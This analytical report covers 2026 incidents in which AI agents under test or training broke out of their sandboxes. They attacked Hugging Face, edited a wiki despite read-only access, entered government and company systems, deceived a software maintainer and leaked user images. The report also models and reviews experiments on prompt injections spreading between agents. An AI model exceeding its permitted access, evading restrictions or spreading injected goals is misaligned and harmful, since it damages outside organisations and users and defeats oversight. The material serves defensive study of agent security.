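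The investigation's independence is debatable. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates under investigation, added one of the seven questions and could remove any non-public information from the text. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the text. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some drafting decisions, although it stands by its claims. The agreed questions did not cover the intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, any targets other than Hugging Face or the quality of OpenAI's response.

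OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak wrote that he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which he says was part of his job, according to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*, which draws on the Associated Press. OpenAI disputes their account and says that an internal review found breaches of clear rules on confidential information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The dispute does not change METR's numbers, but METR relied on conversations with nine OpenAI researchers, and researchers there may be more guarded in the next investigation.

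### Agents that could read the web and began to write on it

OpenAI's agents had also been using a public website as a message board. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that this began in May, when agents doing timed web searches discovered they could edit DSEWiki, a German-language wiki about programming. Their environment was meant to let them read the internet but not write to it. The agents kept posting after the wiki's administrator began deleting their pages.

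Two outside researchers found about 15,000 of these edits by searching the internet, according to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*. OpenAI already knew about them, and *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had kept quiet for weeks. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI said it had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and disclosed it the day after making the connection. The company said it saw the wiki as another example of misalignment, in which a model pursues a goal in ways its developers did not intend, and had already published research on that.

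Fortune (2026) reported that researchers then traced the activity to a dozen more websites. Between May and July, agents made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. They exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. They also requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, which wrote their queries and somebody's access key into a log that anyone could read. The harm to each site was small, but the operators had not agreed to this activity, and some had to clean up afterwards.

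OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* explains that OpenAI sends a notice wherever its models may have bypassed security controls, impaired a service or otherwise affected an outside website, so the total counts a defaced wiki the same as a hacked server. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI is still going through about 50 petabytes of data and says the Hugging Face attack is the most severe case it has found so far.

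Counting systems or organisations can also miss the people affected. Agents in OpenAI's research environment took 53 images that users had uploaded to ChatGPT and posted them on outside image-hosting sites, where anyone with the link could open them, according to Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*. OpenAI could not warn the users, because it had removed the information that linked the images to their accounts.

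### Government systems and Indian companies

On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare statistics service of Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance. It read parts of the program's internal files and settings, listed other files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent opened individual records. These details come from Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report based on Guardian Australia's reporting. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* counts four Australian government bodies among those notified.

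The agency learned of the intrusion twelve weeks after it happened. Until then, it did not know the server was open and could not protect it. OpenAI had discovered the intrusion in August but did not notify the agency until 10 September, when it emailed a mailbox that staff checked once a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had met Australia's deputy prime minister nine days before the email and did not mention the intrusion. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary hearing that the response had not been good enough.

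OpenAI has also confirmed unauthorised access to websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commerce Department, according to Sözcü.

CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency team, announced on 15 October that several AI developers had reported similar cases to it. Agents doing research and evaluation had gone beyond their tasks and read the business records of Indian organisations, including personal data. The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* cites a senior official who named the two developers and described the damage as relatively limited. One victim was an IT company in Noida that had done work for an American firm, and the agents reached it while using the American firm's data. CERT-In has not named the organisations or said how many there are.

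None of the Indian organisations noticed the access themselves, and Services Australia also learned of it from OpenAI. Among these victims, only Hugging Face, which had its own security team and was attacked by hundreds of agents, noticed for itself. The known reach of these incidents is therefore a minimum, and it depends heavily on how thoroughly developers search their own records and how soon they tell people.

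### Tests with a way out

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) responded fastest. From 25 to 28 July, it ran agents that were authorised to attack a simulated computer network and retrieve a flag. AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

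Of 122 runs with seven models, 10 (8%) included actions outside the permitted scope. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the case that most concerned AISI, an agent running on Mythos 5 kept up potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real software maintainer, who rejected the code it offered. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that nobody had specifically instructed it to do this. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts had failed and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

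OpenAI (2026) adds that AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol came across and used an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. Nobody had connected the two agents, whose developers are competitors, but any agent that looks can find what another has left on the open internet.

Several other cases began with a mistake in setting up a test. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access when they did. The invented name of one practice target matched a real website, so a model attacked the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. In August Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems and changed something there, also because of an error by Irregular. Meta has not named the company or said what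 the model changed. Google has also acknowledged an incident and, like Meta and Anthropic, blames a misconfigured test environment, according to Tom's Guide. An error by one testing company can therefore let models from several developers out of their test environments.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Other people's computers can download what an agent publishes to a package library, so the number of affected systems can keep rising after the agent has stopped. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reported a fourth case in September.

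AISI has since tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, entirely in simulation and with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off. The test looked for supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they already trust. Astra completed such an attack against targets outside its scope, without anyone asking it to, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The rise is worrying, but these rates could help to estimate only how likely harm is, not how far it would spread, because a run that compromised one target would count the same as a run that compromised a thousand.

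### Scope against reach, and two ways to read the incidents

| Incident | What the agents had authority to do | What they reached | When | Who noticed or disclosed it | What ended it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | Work alone in a sandbox on a practice program | 41 production workers, several clusters, four accounts elsewhere | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | An unexplained stop, then Hugging Face's lock-out |
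| German wiki | Read the web | About 15,000 edits | From May | Two outside researchers | Unclear |
| Medicare statistics | Unclear | Internal files and settings, one test file | 18 June | OpenAI, in August | Unclear |
| Indian organisations | Research and evaluation tasks | Business records, including personal data | Unclear | The AI developers | Unclear |
| AISI's tests | Attack a simulated network, download tools | 19 actions on the live internet, no known harm | 25–28 July | AISI | AISI stopped the tests |
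| Irregular's test of OpenAI models | Attack simulated targets | One real website | Reported 29 July | Irregular | Irregular paused the tests |
| Meta's test | Take part in a cybersecurity test | One company's internal systems | Confirmed in August | The Information, then Meta | Unclear |
| Anthropic's tests | Take part in cybersecurity tests | Three organisations, and a package on 15 systems | From April | Anthropic | Unclear |

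OpenAI presents the Hugging Face attack as a warning to everyone who runs computer systems. Its report, quoted by CyberScoop, calls the agents' abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape". On this view, the attack's reach was modest only because it happened early, and more capable agents that recruit one another would do far more damage. METR's findings on recruitment partly support this view, since hundreds of agents joined an attack that no person had ordered.

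Others think that talk of "rogue" models lets the companies off too lightly. The National (2026) quotes a widely shared LinkedIn post complaining that the press was discussing "'rogue' models and such, not what OpenAI just did". Much of what happened could support that argument. OpenAI had removed safeguards, let a test continue after tracing an alert to it and resumed testing two days after finding that agents controlled one of its servers. Meta, Google and Anthropic all blamed their incidents on misconfigured environments. According to Pinsent Masons, some commentators even asked whether the disclosures were a stunt to show off the models' power.

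Carelessness is enough to explain the Irregular case, where the model seems to have mistaken a real website for a practice one. It explains less about AISI's tests, where the internet access was deliberate and most runs stayed within scope anyway. At Hugging Face, it explains how the agents got out of their sandbox, but not why they went on to attack a company they recognised as out of bounds. Better sandboxes would probably have prevented most of these incidents, but they would help less with agents in ordinary use, which often need accounts and internet access to do their jobs. It is harder to judge how those agents would behave, because these cases all came from training, research or testing. OpenAI maintains that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe.

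Attackers who deliberately directed AI agents reached more organisations in a single campaign than any of these incidents is known to have reached. In September, according to Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*, the security company GreyNoise reported that a campaign against print-management software had compromised 395 organisations in 48 countries. At one American high school, the attacker had administrator rights over the whole network within seven minutes of getting in. In late October, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described agents entering Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. It is unclear whether people directed those agents, as in the campaign GreyNoise reported, or whether the agents acted without direction, as in the Hugging Face attack.

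## The mathematics of contagion between agents

Suppose that an affected agent's output reaches k other agents, and that each of them adopts the harmful instruction with probability p and passes it on in the same way. The first agent then affects kp others on average. This product is the reproduction number, R, and the nth hop adds an average of Rⁿ agents. If R is above the threshold of 1, each hop adds more agents than the last, and an outbreak can grow until it runs short of agents to affect. If R is below 1, each hop adds fewer and the chain dies out.

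A chain below the threshold still does some harm. Over all its hops, it reaches 1 + R + R² + ... = 1/(1 − R) agents, including the seed. That is 2 agents if R is 0.5, 10 if R is 0.9 and 100 if R is 0.99, so every seed can do serious harm in a network just under the threshold.

The fan-out k must count every agent that an affected agent reaches before it recovers. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) calculate it as the rate at which an affected agent hands work to others, divided by the rate at which affected agents recover. An agent that sends six messages an hour and recovers after half an hour has a fan-out of 3. If nobody cleans it for five hours, the fan-out is 30. If p is 0.1, R is 0.3 in the first case and 3 in the second, even though the message and the agents are the same.

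### Why a message has no R of its own

Labeling a disease with a single R is a simplification, because transmission depends on the host, the pathogen and the environment, as *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* explains. Labeling a harmful message this way works even less well, because the agents' operator can multiply k by changing one setting on a shared folder.

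Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, planted a false claim with one of six agents, all running grok-4.3, and varied only whether each agent had two, four or five links. R, the average number of agents that adopted the claim directly from the first, was 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 respectively. One third of exposed agents adopted the claim in each case, so going from two links to four was enough to raise R above 1.

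The constant one third came from the design of the experiment. The researchers told each agent how reliable its own source was and presented the false report as 80% reliable. An agent believed the false report whenever its own source had a lower score, which was true of two of the six sources. The result therefore confirms the arithmetic but does not show how gullible agents are in practice. In the fully linked network, the false report never got beyond the first hop in the 12 tasks that the researchers followed to the end, because every agent that would believe it had already heard it. Six agents are also too few for R, which describes the start of an outbreak in a large population.

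Extra links don't always raise R. Niu and colleagues prove that if every sender divides a fixed amount of communication among its contacts, and all agents are equally susceptible, R stays the same however many links there are. Adding names to the address book of an agent that sends ten messages a day therefore makes no difference, but giving a shared file more readers raises R because its writer can reach them all without any extra communication.

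A single k and p are not enough when agents differ from one another. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives an invented example with two classes, networked agents that can write to shared files and more isolated agents that mostly read them. An affected networked agent affects 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones. An affected isolated agent affects 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 other isolated ones. Anyone who tested only one class would find an R below 1 (0.75 or 0.45) and expect every chain to die out. For the two classes together, R is the largest eigenvalue of the table of four numbers, the factor by which the number of newly affected agents grows per hop once the mix of classes has settled. Here R is 1.09, because harm that passes from networked agents to isolated ones can come back. Halving the 0.40 would lower R to 0.96,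 even though the spread within each class would stay the same.

### The Agent Smith model

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presented an early model of contagion between agents. The agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a model that takes in images as well as text, and each kept a small album of images. In every round, software randomly paired each questioner with an answerer, assigning the roles at random too. The questioner chose an image from its album and asked about it, and the answerer saved a copy. The researchers had altered one image so that a questioner holding it would nearly always choose it, and so that both agents in the chat would produce a harmful sentence picked in advance. When an album was full, each new image replaced the oldest, so an agent could recover by losing the altered image.

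If c(t) is the share of agents that carry the image at the start of round t, then

c(t+1) = (1 − γ)c(t) + βc(t)(1 − c(t))/2

The first term is the carriers remaining from the previous round after a fraction γ have recovered. The second is the new carriers. A chat can create one only if the questioner has the image and the answerer does not, which has probability c(t)(1 − c(t)). The image then passes to the answerer with probability β. The 2 appears because each chat involves two agents and the image can pass in only one direction.

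While carriers are rare, 1 − c(t) is close to 1, so each carrier creates about β/2 new ones per round. It goes on doing so for 1/γ rounds on average, which makes R equal to β/(2γ). The image therefore spreads only if β is greater than 2γ. The share of carriers stops changing when c(t+1) equals c(t), and solving for that gives

c = 1 − 2γ/β

With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, R is 4 and the share settles at 75%, though individual agents keep losing the image and getting it back. If β is 2γ or less, the share falls to zero from any starting point. Gu and colleagues propose this condition as the test a defence has to pass. Cutting the albums from ten images to two raises γ, but it was not enough. In one version of the attack on 256 agents, it delayed the point at which 90% were misbehaving from about round 17 to about round 23.

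If every exposure succeeds and no agent recovers (β = 1, γ = 0), infecting a billion agents takes about 17 more rounds than infecting a million. The agents chat in separate rounds, and a carrier is the questioner in only half of them, so the recurrence multiplies the number of carriers by 1.5 per round. A thousandfold increase therefore takes ln 1,000/ln 1.5 rounds. Gu and colleagues give a figure of about 14 because they replaced the recurrence with a differential equation, in which the number of carriers grows continuously and multiplies by e^0.5, or about 1.65, per round. A thousandfold increase then takes 2 ln 1,000 rounds, or 13.8. With either method, making the population a thousand times larger adds only a fixed number of rounds.

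The abstract and first figure describe the attack on a million agents as starting from one agent, but the researchers put the image in 1,024 albums at the outset to save computing costs. Nearly all the agents were misbehaving before round 32. By the recurrence, spreading from one carrier to 1,024 would have taken about 17 extra rounds. No simulation showed one agent infecting a million, but the extrapolation is reasonable because the smaller simulations did start from one agent.

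### How a seed can fail when R is above 1

The recurrence tracks shares of a large population and predicts growth from any start as long as R is above 1. But a single carrier can recover before it passes anything on. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, a chain that starts from one carrier dies out one time in six, even though R is 4.

Let q be the probability that the chain of harm from one affected agent dies out. If that agent affects m others, all m of their chains must die out too, which has probability qᵐ. So q must equal the average of qᵐ over the possible values of m. It therefore depends on how m varies as well as on its mean.

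If all agents are equally likely to spread the harm and differ only by luck, m follows a Poisson distribution and

q = e^(−R(1 − q))

For R = 2 this gives q = 0.20, so one seed in five comes to nothing.

Now suppose that a few agents do most of the spreading. Epidemiologists give each case its own expected number of new cases, as *Inferring pandemic growth rates from sequence data* describes, and assume that these expected numbers follow a gamma distribution with mean R. The actual number of new cases then follows a negative binomial distribution. Its dispersion parameter, usually written k but here κ to keep it apart from the fan-out, is smaller when transmission is more concentrated. The equation for q becomes

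q = (1 + R(1 − q)/κ)^(−κ)

For the original strain of the COVID-19 virus, the dispersion parameter κ was about 0.1, so roughly 10% of cases caused 80% of new infections, according to *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants*. With κ = 0.1 and an average of two new infections per case (R = 2), the probability q that an outbreak starting from one case dies out is 0.89.

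| With R = 2 | Poisson | Concentrated (κ = 0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affected agents that affect no other | 14% | 74% |
| Variance in the number that each affects | 2 | 42 |
| Chance that one seed's chain dies out | 20% | 89% |
| Chance that at least one of ten seeds starts an outbreak | Almost 100% | 69% |

*Low dispersion in the infectiousness of COVID-19 cases implies difficulty in control* gives the formula for the variances, R + R²/κ. If a laboratory released one seed into the concentrated network, the chain would die out nine times in ten, and the laboratory might well conclude that the network was safe. The average number of onward infections is still 2, so the few chains that survive must be large enough to offset those that die out. After many hops, the surviving chains are about nine times as large as the average over all seeds.

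There may also be many seeds, since even a rare failure becomes likely over enough decisions. If each seed has an 11% chance of starting an outbreak, the first outbreak would take about nine seeds on average.

Concentration can produce a large outbreak even when R is below 1. Suppose one agent in a thousand writes a bulletin for 2,000 readers, no other agent has any readers, and p is 0.4. The average fan-out is 2 and R is 0.8. Most seeds affect no other agents, but a seed that is a bulletin writer affects 800 in one hop.

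There is some evidence that transmission between agents is concentrated, though less than in this example. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) followed a prompt injection through simulated groups of 30 people, each with an AI assistant that read and wrote files but had no direct contact with the other assistants. Of the affected assistants, 53% passed the injection to no other, and the 20% that passed it on most caused 69% of the transmissions. Since each assistant caught the injection from at most one other, the average number of transmissions per affected assistant was slightly below 1. If the average were 0.9, about 41% of affected assistants would pass the injection to no other by chance alone, compared with 79% if κ = 0.1.

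### What one hub does

Concentration often arises because some agents have far more contacts than others. If harm can pass along each link with probability p, the threshold for p is 1/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 wherever one agent can pass something to another and a 0 everywhere else. The number of routes through the network grows by a factor of about λ with each extra hop. If every agent has k links, λ is k, and the threshold is again kp = 1. Niu and colleagues derive the general version, in which R is λ multiplied by the chance of adoption and the amount of exposure per link.

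Suppose 100 agents work in 50 pairs, and each agent exchanges messages only with its partner. Then λ is 1 and so is the threshold, which means that no chain can keep growing. Next, the operator adds a scheduling agent that exchanges messages with all 100. Give the hub a weight x and each of the others a weight y. For an eigenvalue, λ times an agent's weight has to equal the sum of its neighbours' weights. The hub has 100 neighbours, and each of the others has the hub and a partner, so

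λx = 100y and λy = x + y

Eliminating x and y leaves λ² − λ = 100, so λ is about 10.5. The threshold for p drops from 1 to 0.095.

The average number of links, about 3 with the hub included, would have given a very different threshold of one third. At p = 0.2, an engineer using the average would calculate an R of 0.6 and expect chains to die out, but λp is 2.1.

The eigenvalue includes routes that take harm from an ordinary agent to the hub and back, which makes sense if agents can recover and then relapse. If each agent can catch the harm only once and each link has only one chance to pass it on, 1/λ exaggerates the danger in such a small network. At p = 0.2, a chain that starts with an ordinary agent would reach the hub 23% of the time, then affect about 23 more agents and end. Without the hub, it could never affect more than two.

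### How many agents have to resist

If a share v of agents is immune to a harmful instruction, only 1 − v of the agents that would have adopted it can still do so, and R falls to R(1 − v). Growth stops once this is no more than 1, so the share that has to be resistant is

v = 1 − 1/R

If each infected agent would infect R others on average when none are immune, the share of agents that must be immune to stop the spread is 1 − 1/R. That is half the agents when R is 2, three quarters when R is 4 and 90% when R is 10. The same formula gives the share of agents that carried the image once its spread levelled off in the Agent Smith model, which is 75% for an R of 4. The two match because agents that already carry the image can't catch it again, so they slow the spread just as immune agents would.

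Real filters miss some attempts, so an agent whose filter catches a fraction e of them counts as only a fraction e of a resistant agent. With R at 4, a filter that catches 70% of attempts cannot stop the spread even if every agent has one, because stopping it requires catching more than 75%.

The formula assumes that agents have similar numbers of contacts and that the resistant ones are a random selection. In the network of 50 pairs and a hub, the hub has far more contacts than any other agent. At p = 0.2, R is 2.1, and the formula gives 52% as the share of agents that must be resistant, or 53 of the 101. If the hub is among them, making the other 52 resistant was unnecessary. Otherwise 53 are too few, and about 76 of the 100 ordinary agents would have to be resistant. An operator who knew which agent was the hub could contain the spread by screening what it reads with a filter that caught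 just over 80% of attempts.

Screening hubs works better than protecting agents at random when some agents have far more contacts than others and the same agents remain hubs long enough for an operator to find them. It helps little when every agent has about the same number of contacts. It can also fail if harm can bypass the screened hub through a second one.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* supports both parts of this claim. In the groups of 30, the three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run. One file led to 22 of the 30 infections in its run, 14 of them when assistants read it directly, so screening a popular file may work better than screening any agent. But in smaller groups of 3 to 12, no measure of the network's structure predicted how far the injection would spread. Those networks were random and very small, so they were unlikely to have a hub.

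### Assumptions that agents break

The formula R = kp assumes that every affected agent spreads harm equally well. *EVOMAL* (2026), which models how harmful programs spread through a library that coding agents write and reuse, states this assumption explicitly. Its model gives every infected item the same chance of transmission in every round and covers only the early phase, before infected items start to compete for the same targets.

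A language model rarely copies a message exactly. It summarises, rewords and omits, so an instruction may lose its power to spread after a few hops. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread themselves between agents, therefore measures the chance of infection repeatedly along a chain of agents. If R starts at 2 and halves with every hop, the first four hops add 2, 2, 1 and 0.25 agents on average, and the chain ends with about six affected agents, including the first, whereas extrapolating from the first hop alone would give unlimited growth.

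Agents seem to limit an injection's spread more by leaving it out than by rewording it. In one version of the attack in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the assistants had to carry the injection in memory alone. Affected assistants left it out of about a third of the files they wrote at the first hop and about two thirds at the second and third, though the later figures rest on few files. In the main version, the injection told assistants to send each new file to the attacker's server, which restored a clean copy of the injection, so the text didn't degrade from hop to hop. An agent may also keep the harmful goal but lose the instruction to pass it on. A count of affected agents that includes such cases will overstate how many can still spread the harm.

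Recovery is the second weak point. Many infectious diseases leave people immune for a while after they recover, and the outbreak ends. With R at 2, random contact and lasting immunity, an outbreak that takes off affects about 80% of the population once and then ends. If recovered agents can be reinfected at once, the harm may never end, and about 50% of agents are affected at any given time. Agents tend to follow the second pattern. Wu and colleagues point out that resetting an agent clears the infection but leaves the agent as susceptible as before, so an infected file still in circulation can reinfect it.

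Niu and colleagues also include agents that check a false claim in advance, at a rate v, and forget the correction at a rate ω. The share of agents susceptible to the claim is then ω/(v + ω). If an agent checks once a day on average and a correction lasts a day on average, half the agents are susceptible at any moment and R is half what it would be without checking. If the correction lasts only an hour, 96% are susceptible and checking reduces R by only 4%.

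Finally, agents don't meet at random. In the Agent Smith model, each agent draws a new partner from the whole population every round, while an office assistant hears from the same few colleagues every day. When those colleagues also read one another's files, much of an affected agent's output goes to agents that are already affected. The 30-person groups in *Share-Borne AI Virus* were clustered in this way. Although each assistant affected early on affected more than one other, the total grew roughly in a straight line, by about one assistant every two time steps.

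Ignoring repeated contact can greatly inflate R. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects an R of 21 to 32 for a self-spreading attack on agents with five peers each, assuming that operators clean 5% of the affected agents in every cycle. An agent can reach such a total only by continually meeting new peers or by affecting the same five again after operators clean them.

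## What experiments show about contagion between agents

In 2024, two research groups showed that a harmful instruction could copy itself from one AI system to another. Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* showed this with agents that sent each other messages. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi's worm, Morris II, spread through email assistants that automatically filed incoming mail and retrieved it when writing new messages. An assistant could therefore copy an infected email into the next message it sent. According to *AgentWorm*, Morris II stopped spreading once the assistant no longer retrieved the infected email.

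Like the Agent Smith simulation, these attacks used systems that already exchanged messages. By 2026, researchers were testing harder cases, including agents that kept private memories and could not contact each other.

### Assistants that share files but never talk

*Share-Borne AI Virus*, the file-sharing study from September 2026, ran its main tests in 36 simulated settings of 3 to 12 people each, such as a customer support team or friends organising a social gathering. Each assistant had a private memory and acted only when its user asked it to read, write or edit a file. One file in each setting carried a planted goal. To spread, the goal had to enter an assistant's memory, then a file that the assistant later wrote for an unrelated task, and then the memory of another assistant that read that file.

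The researchers counted how many assistants adopted a planted goal and, separately, how many also kept enough of the instructions to pass it on. One such goal was to remember that the user prefers Coca-Cola. An assistant could save this preference but lose the instruction to repeat it in future files. All the assistants in a group ran on the same model.

| Model | Adopted the goal | Could also pass it on | Chance of adopting it from one infected file | Runs that reached a fourth hop | Chance of a chain continuing at each hop |
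| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 69% | 24% | 0.71 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 76% | 44% | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 94% | 61% | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% | 100% | 76% | 0.98 |

With GPT-5.6 Luna, about half the surviving chains died out every two hops. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro they hardly died out at all, and the chance of a chain continuing was 0.98. That figure is less certain than it looks, because a chain had clearly stopped in only 4 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 69 runs. Many chains ended only because the simulation did, and the researchers reasonably didn't count those as failures. A chain also continues if just one assistant at the latest hop affects another, so it can survive even if most assistants never pass the goal on.

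Assistants usually adopted the goal once they had read an infected file, but only 18% to 55% of the files that unaffected assistants read were infected, depending on the model. Assistants that had saved the goal almost always still had it 15 time steps later, but they did not always pass it on when writing files. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro put the goal into about 85% of the files they wrote after adopting it, and the other two models did so about half as often.

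Most of the planted goals were harmless preferences or false beliefs. When the researchers repeated the test with only dangerous goals, such as weakening a security control or falsifying a financial record, the goals spread less. The share of assistants adopting them fell from 38% to 27% with GPT-5.6 Luna and from 98% to 91% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of runs reaching a fourth hop fell from 24% to 8% with Luna and from 76% to 39% with DeepSeek. The researchers write that no measure rose for any model, but their figures show that the share of assistants able to pass the goal on rose from 71% to 89% with DeepSeek and from 73% to 80% with GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers ran each setting only once with the dangerous goals, so the rises may be chance, but the rises give no reason to think these two models are better at stopping dangerous goals than harmless ones.

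### Thirty assistants and three infected files

The researchers tested three larger groups. Each had 30 assistants and started with three infected files. The attack reached 60–80% of the assistants with GPT-5.6 Luna, 77–97% with Kimi-K2.6 and 90–100% with the other two models. The longest chain of infection had eight hops.

R, the average number of others that each affected assistant went on to affect, was above 1 at the start for every model. For assistants affected in the first 15 time steps, it was 1.3 with GPT-5.6 Luna, 1.6 with GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 2.1 with Kimi-K2.6. For those affected in the next 15 steps, it was between 0.4 and 0.9, because fewer clean assistants remained. These are rough estimates from three runs per model. The 2.1 for Kimi-K2.6 comes from 25 assistants, one of which affected 19 others. Without that assistant, the average would be about 1.4.

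The total still grew only linearly, because the goal could spread only as fast as people exchanged files. A few assistants caused most of the transmissions, except with GPT-5.6 Luna, where no assistant affected more than three others.

An infected file can keep spreading the goal after one assistant has resisted it. In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, the first assistant to read an infected file never adopted the goal, but three others that read it later did. The chains that started from those three accounted for 25 of the run's 28 affected assistants. In another run, a chain affected no new assistants for 23 time steps and then reached five more.

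### What the set-up contributed

The researchers planned all the contacts in advance. In the groups of 30, they placed 65–80% of the assistants within three hops of a starting assistant and made sure that at least two separate files could reach each one. They wanted outbreaks that would neither die out nor take over too easily. The results are therefore good evidence of what assistants do when infected files reach them, but little evidence of how often files would follow the same paths in a real office.

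An AI agent also tailored the attack to each model, revising it over many trial runs until it reached a second hop in more than half of them. This took 109 runs and $1.71 of model use for GPT-OSS-120B, and 4,002 runs and $199 for GPT-5.6 Luna, not counting the cost of the agent doing the revising. The researchers stopped the search on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs, when about one run in five was reaching a second hop. They conclude that better resistance makes an attack more expensive to develop but doesn't prevent it. That seems right for GPT-5.6 Luna, since $199 would not deter a criminal. For Grok 4.6 it is a guess based only on the GPT-5.6 Luna search, which also went badly for a long time before it succeeded.

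Within each group, all the agents ran on the same model. An attack tuned to one model may work poorly on another, so R might be lower in an office where people use different assistants. An attacker who wanted to reach all of them would need an attack that worked on several models.

The attack probably benefited most from the attacker's server, which restored a clean copy at each hop. The researchers tested the version without the server only on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It affected at least one assistant in 38% of runs, reached a second hop in 30% and a fourth in 5%. Overall, 21% of assistants adopted the goal along with the means to spread it. Contagion therefore did not depend entirely on the server, but the comparison is imperfect because the test without it used a different model and a shorter search for a good attack.

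Between 96% and 100% of affected assistants also sent the server at least one of their users' files. The attacker collected an average of 29 files per group of 30 with GPT-5.6 Luna and 73 with GPT-OSS-120B. An assistant can leak files after only one hop, so measuring only how far the goal spread would understate the damage in a group where the chain ended early.

### Measured hops and projected outbreaks

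*AgentWorm*, from March 2026, tested a self-spreading attack on unmodified copies of OpenClaw, the open-source agent software that *Share-Borne AI Virus* also used. OpenClaw runs on users' own machines, and its agents can join group chats with other agents. The researchers ran 2,250 trials on a private network with five models. They counted a trial as a success only if the victim saved the attack in its settings, ran the harmful command after a restart, and then sent the attack on.

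By this standard, 63% of trials succeeded, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. The attack could try each victim up to three times. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate rose from 54% after one attempt to 78% after three. The probability p in the formula R = kp therefore depends on how often an agent is exposed to the attack as well as on the model it uses.

The attack's success depended more on how it was delivered than on which harmful command it carried. An infected agent could recommend an add-on package from OpenClaw's marketplace, share a link to a web page or send the attack as a message. The package worked in 82% of trials, the message in 55% and the link in 51%. The package usually worked even on models that resisted the message.

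The researchers then followed 90 chains for up to five hops. The chance of success at each hop was 96% for the package, 86% for the link and 74% for the message. With the first two, each agent passed on a pointer to an intact copy stored elsewhere. With the message, each agent had to write the attack out again, and the wording grew weaker and vaguer with each hop. The server in *Share-Borne AI Virus* also prevented this kind of degradation. In both studies the longest-lasting spread depended on something outside the agents, which gives defenders a weak point that biological contagion lacks. Removing one package from a marketplace could stop every affected agent from spreading the attack.

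Results beyond the fifth hop are projections. The researchers applied their measured success rates to a model of 40,000 agents, roughly the number of active OpenClaw installations, in which each agent meets five others per cycle. In the model, the share of agents affected settles at 95–97% if operators clean 5% of affected agents per cycle, and at 37–58% if they clean half.

These percentages depend more on the model's assumptions than on the trials. The model leaves out repeated contact within groups and assumes all agents are equally vulnerable, although some real agents have stricter settings. If each agent meets only one other per cycle and operators clean half of those affected, the modeled outbreak dies out. The researchers expect real spread to be slower, because other messages would bury the attack and people in the chat might notice it. The trials make a self-sustaining outbreak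 among OpenClaw agents plausible, but nobody has measured the contact rates needed to predict its size.

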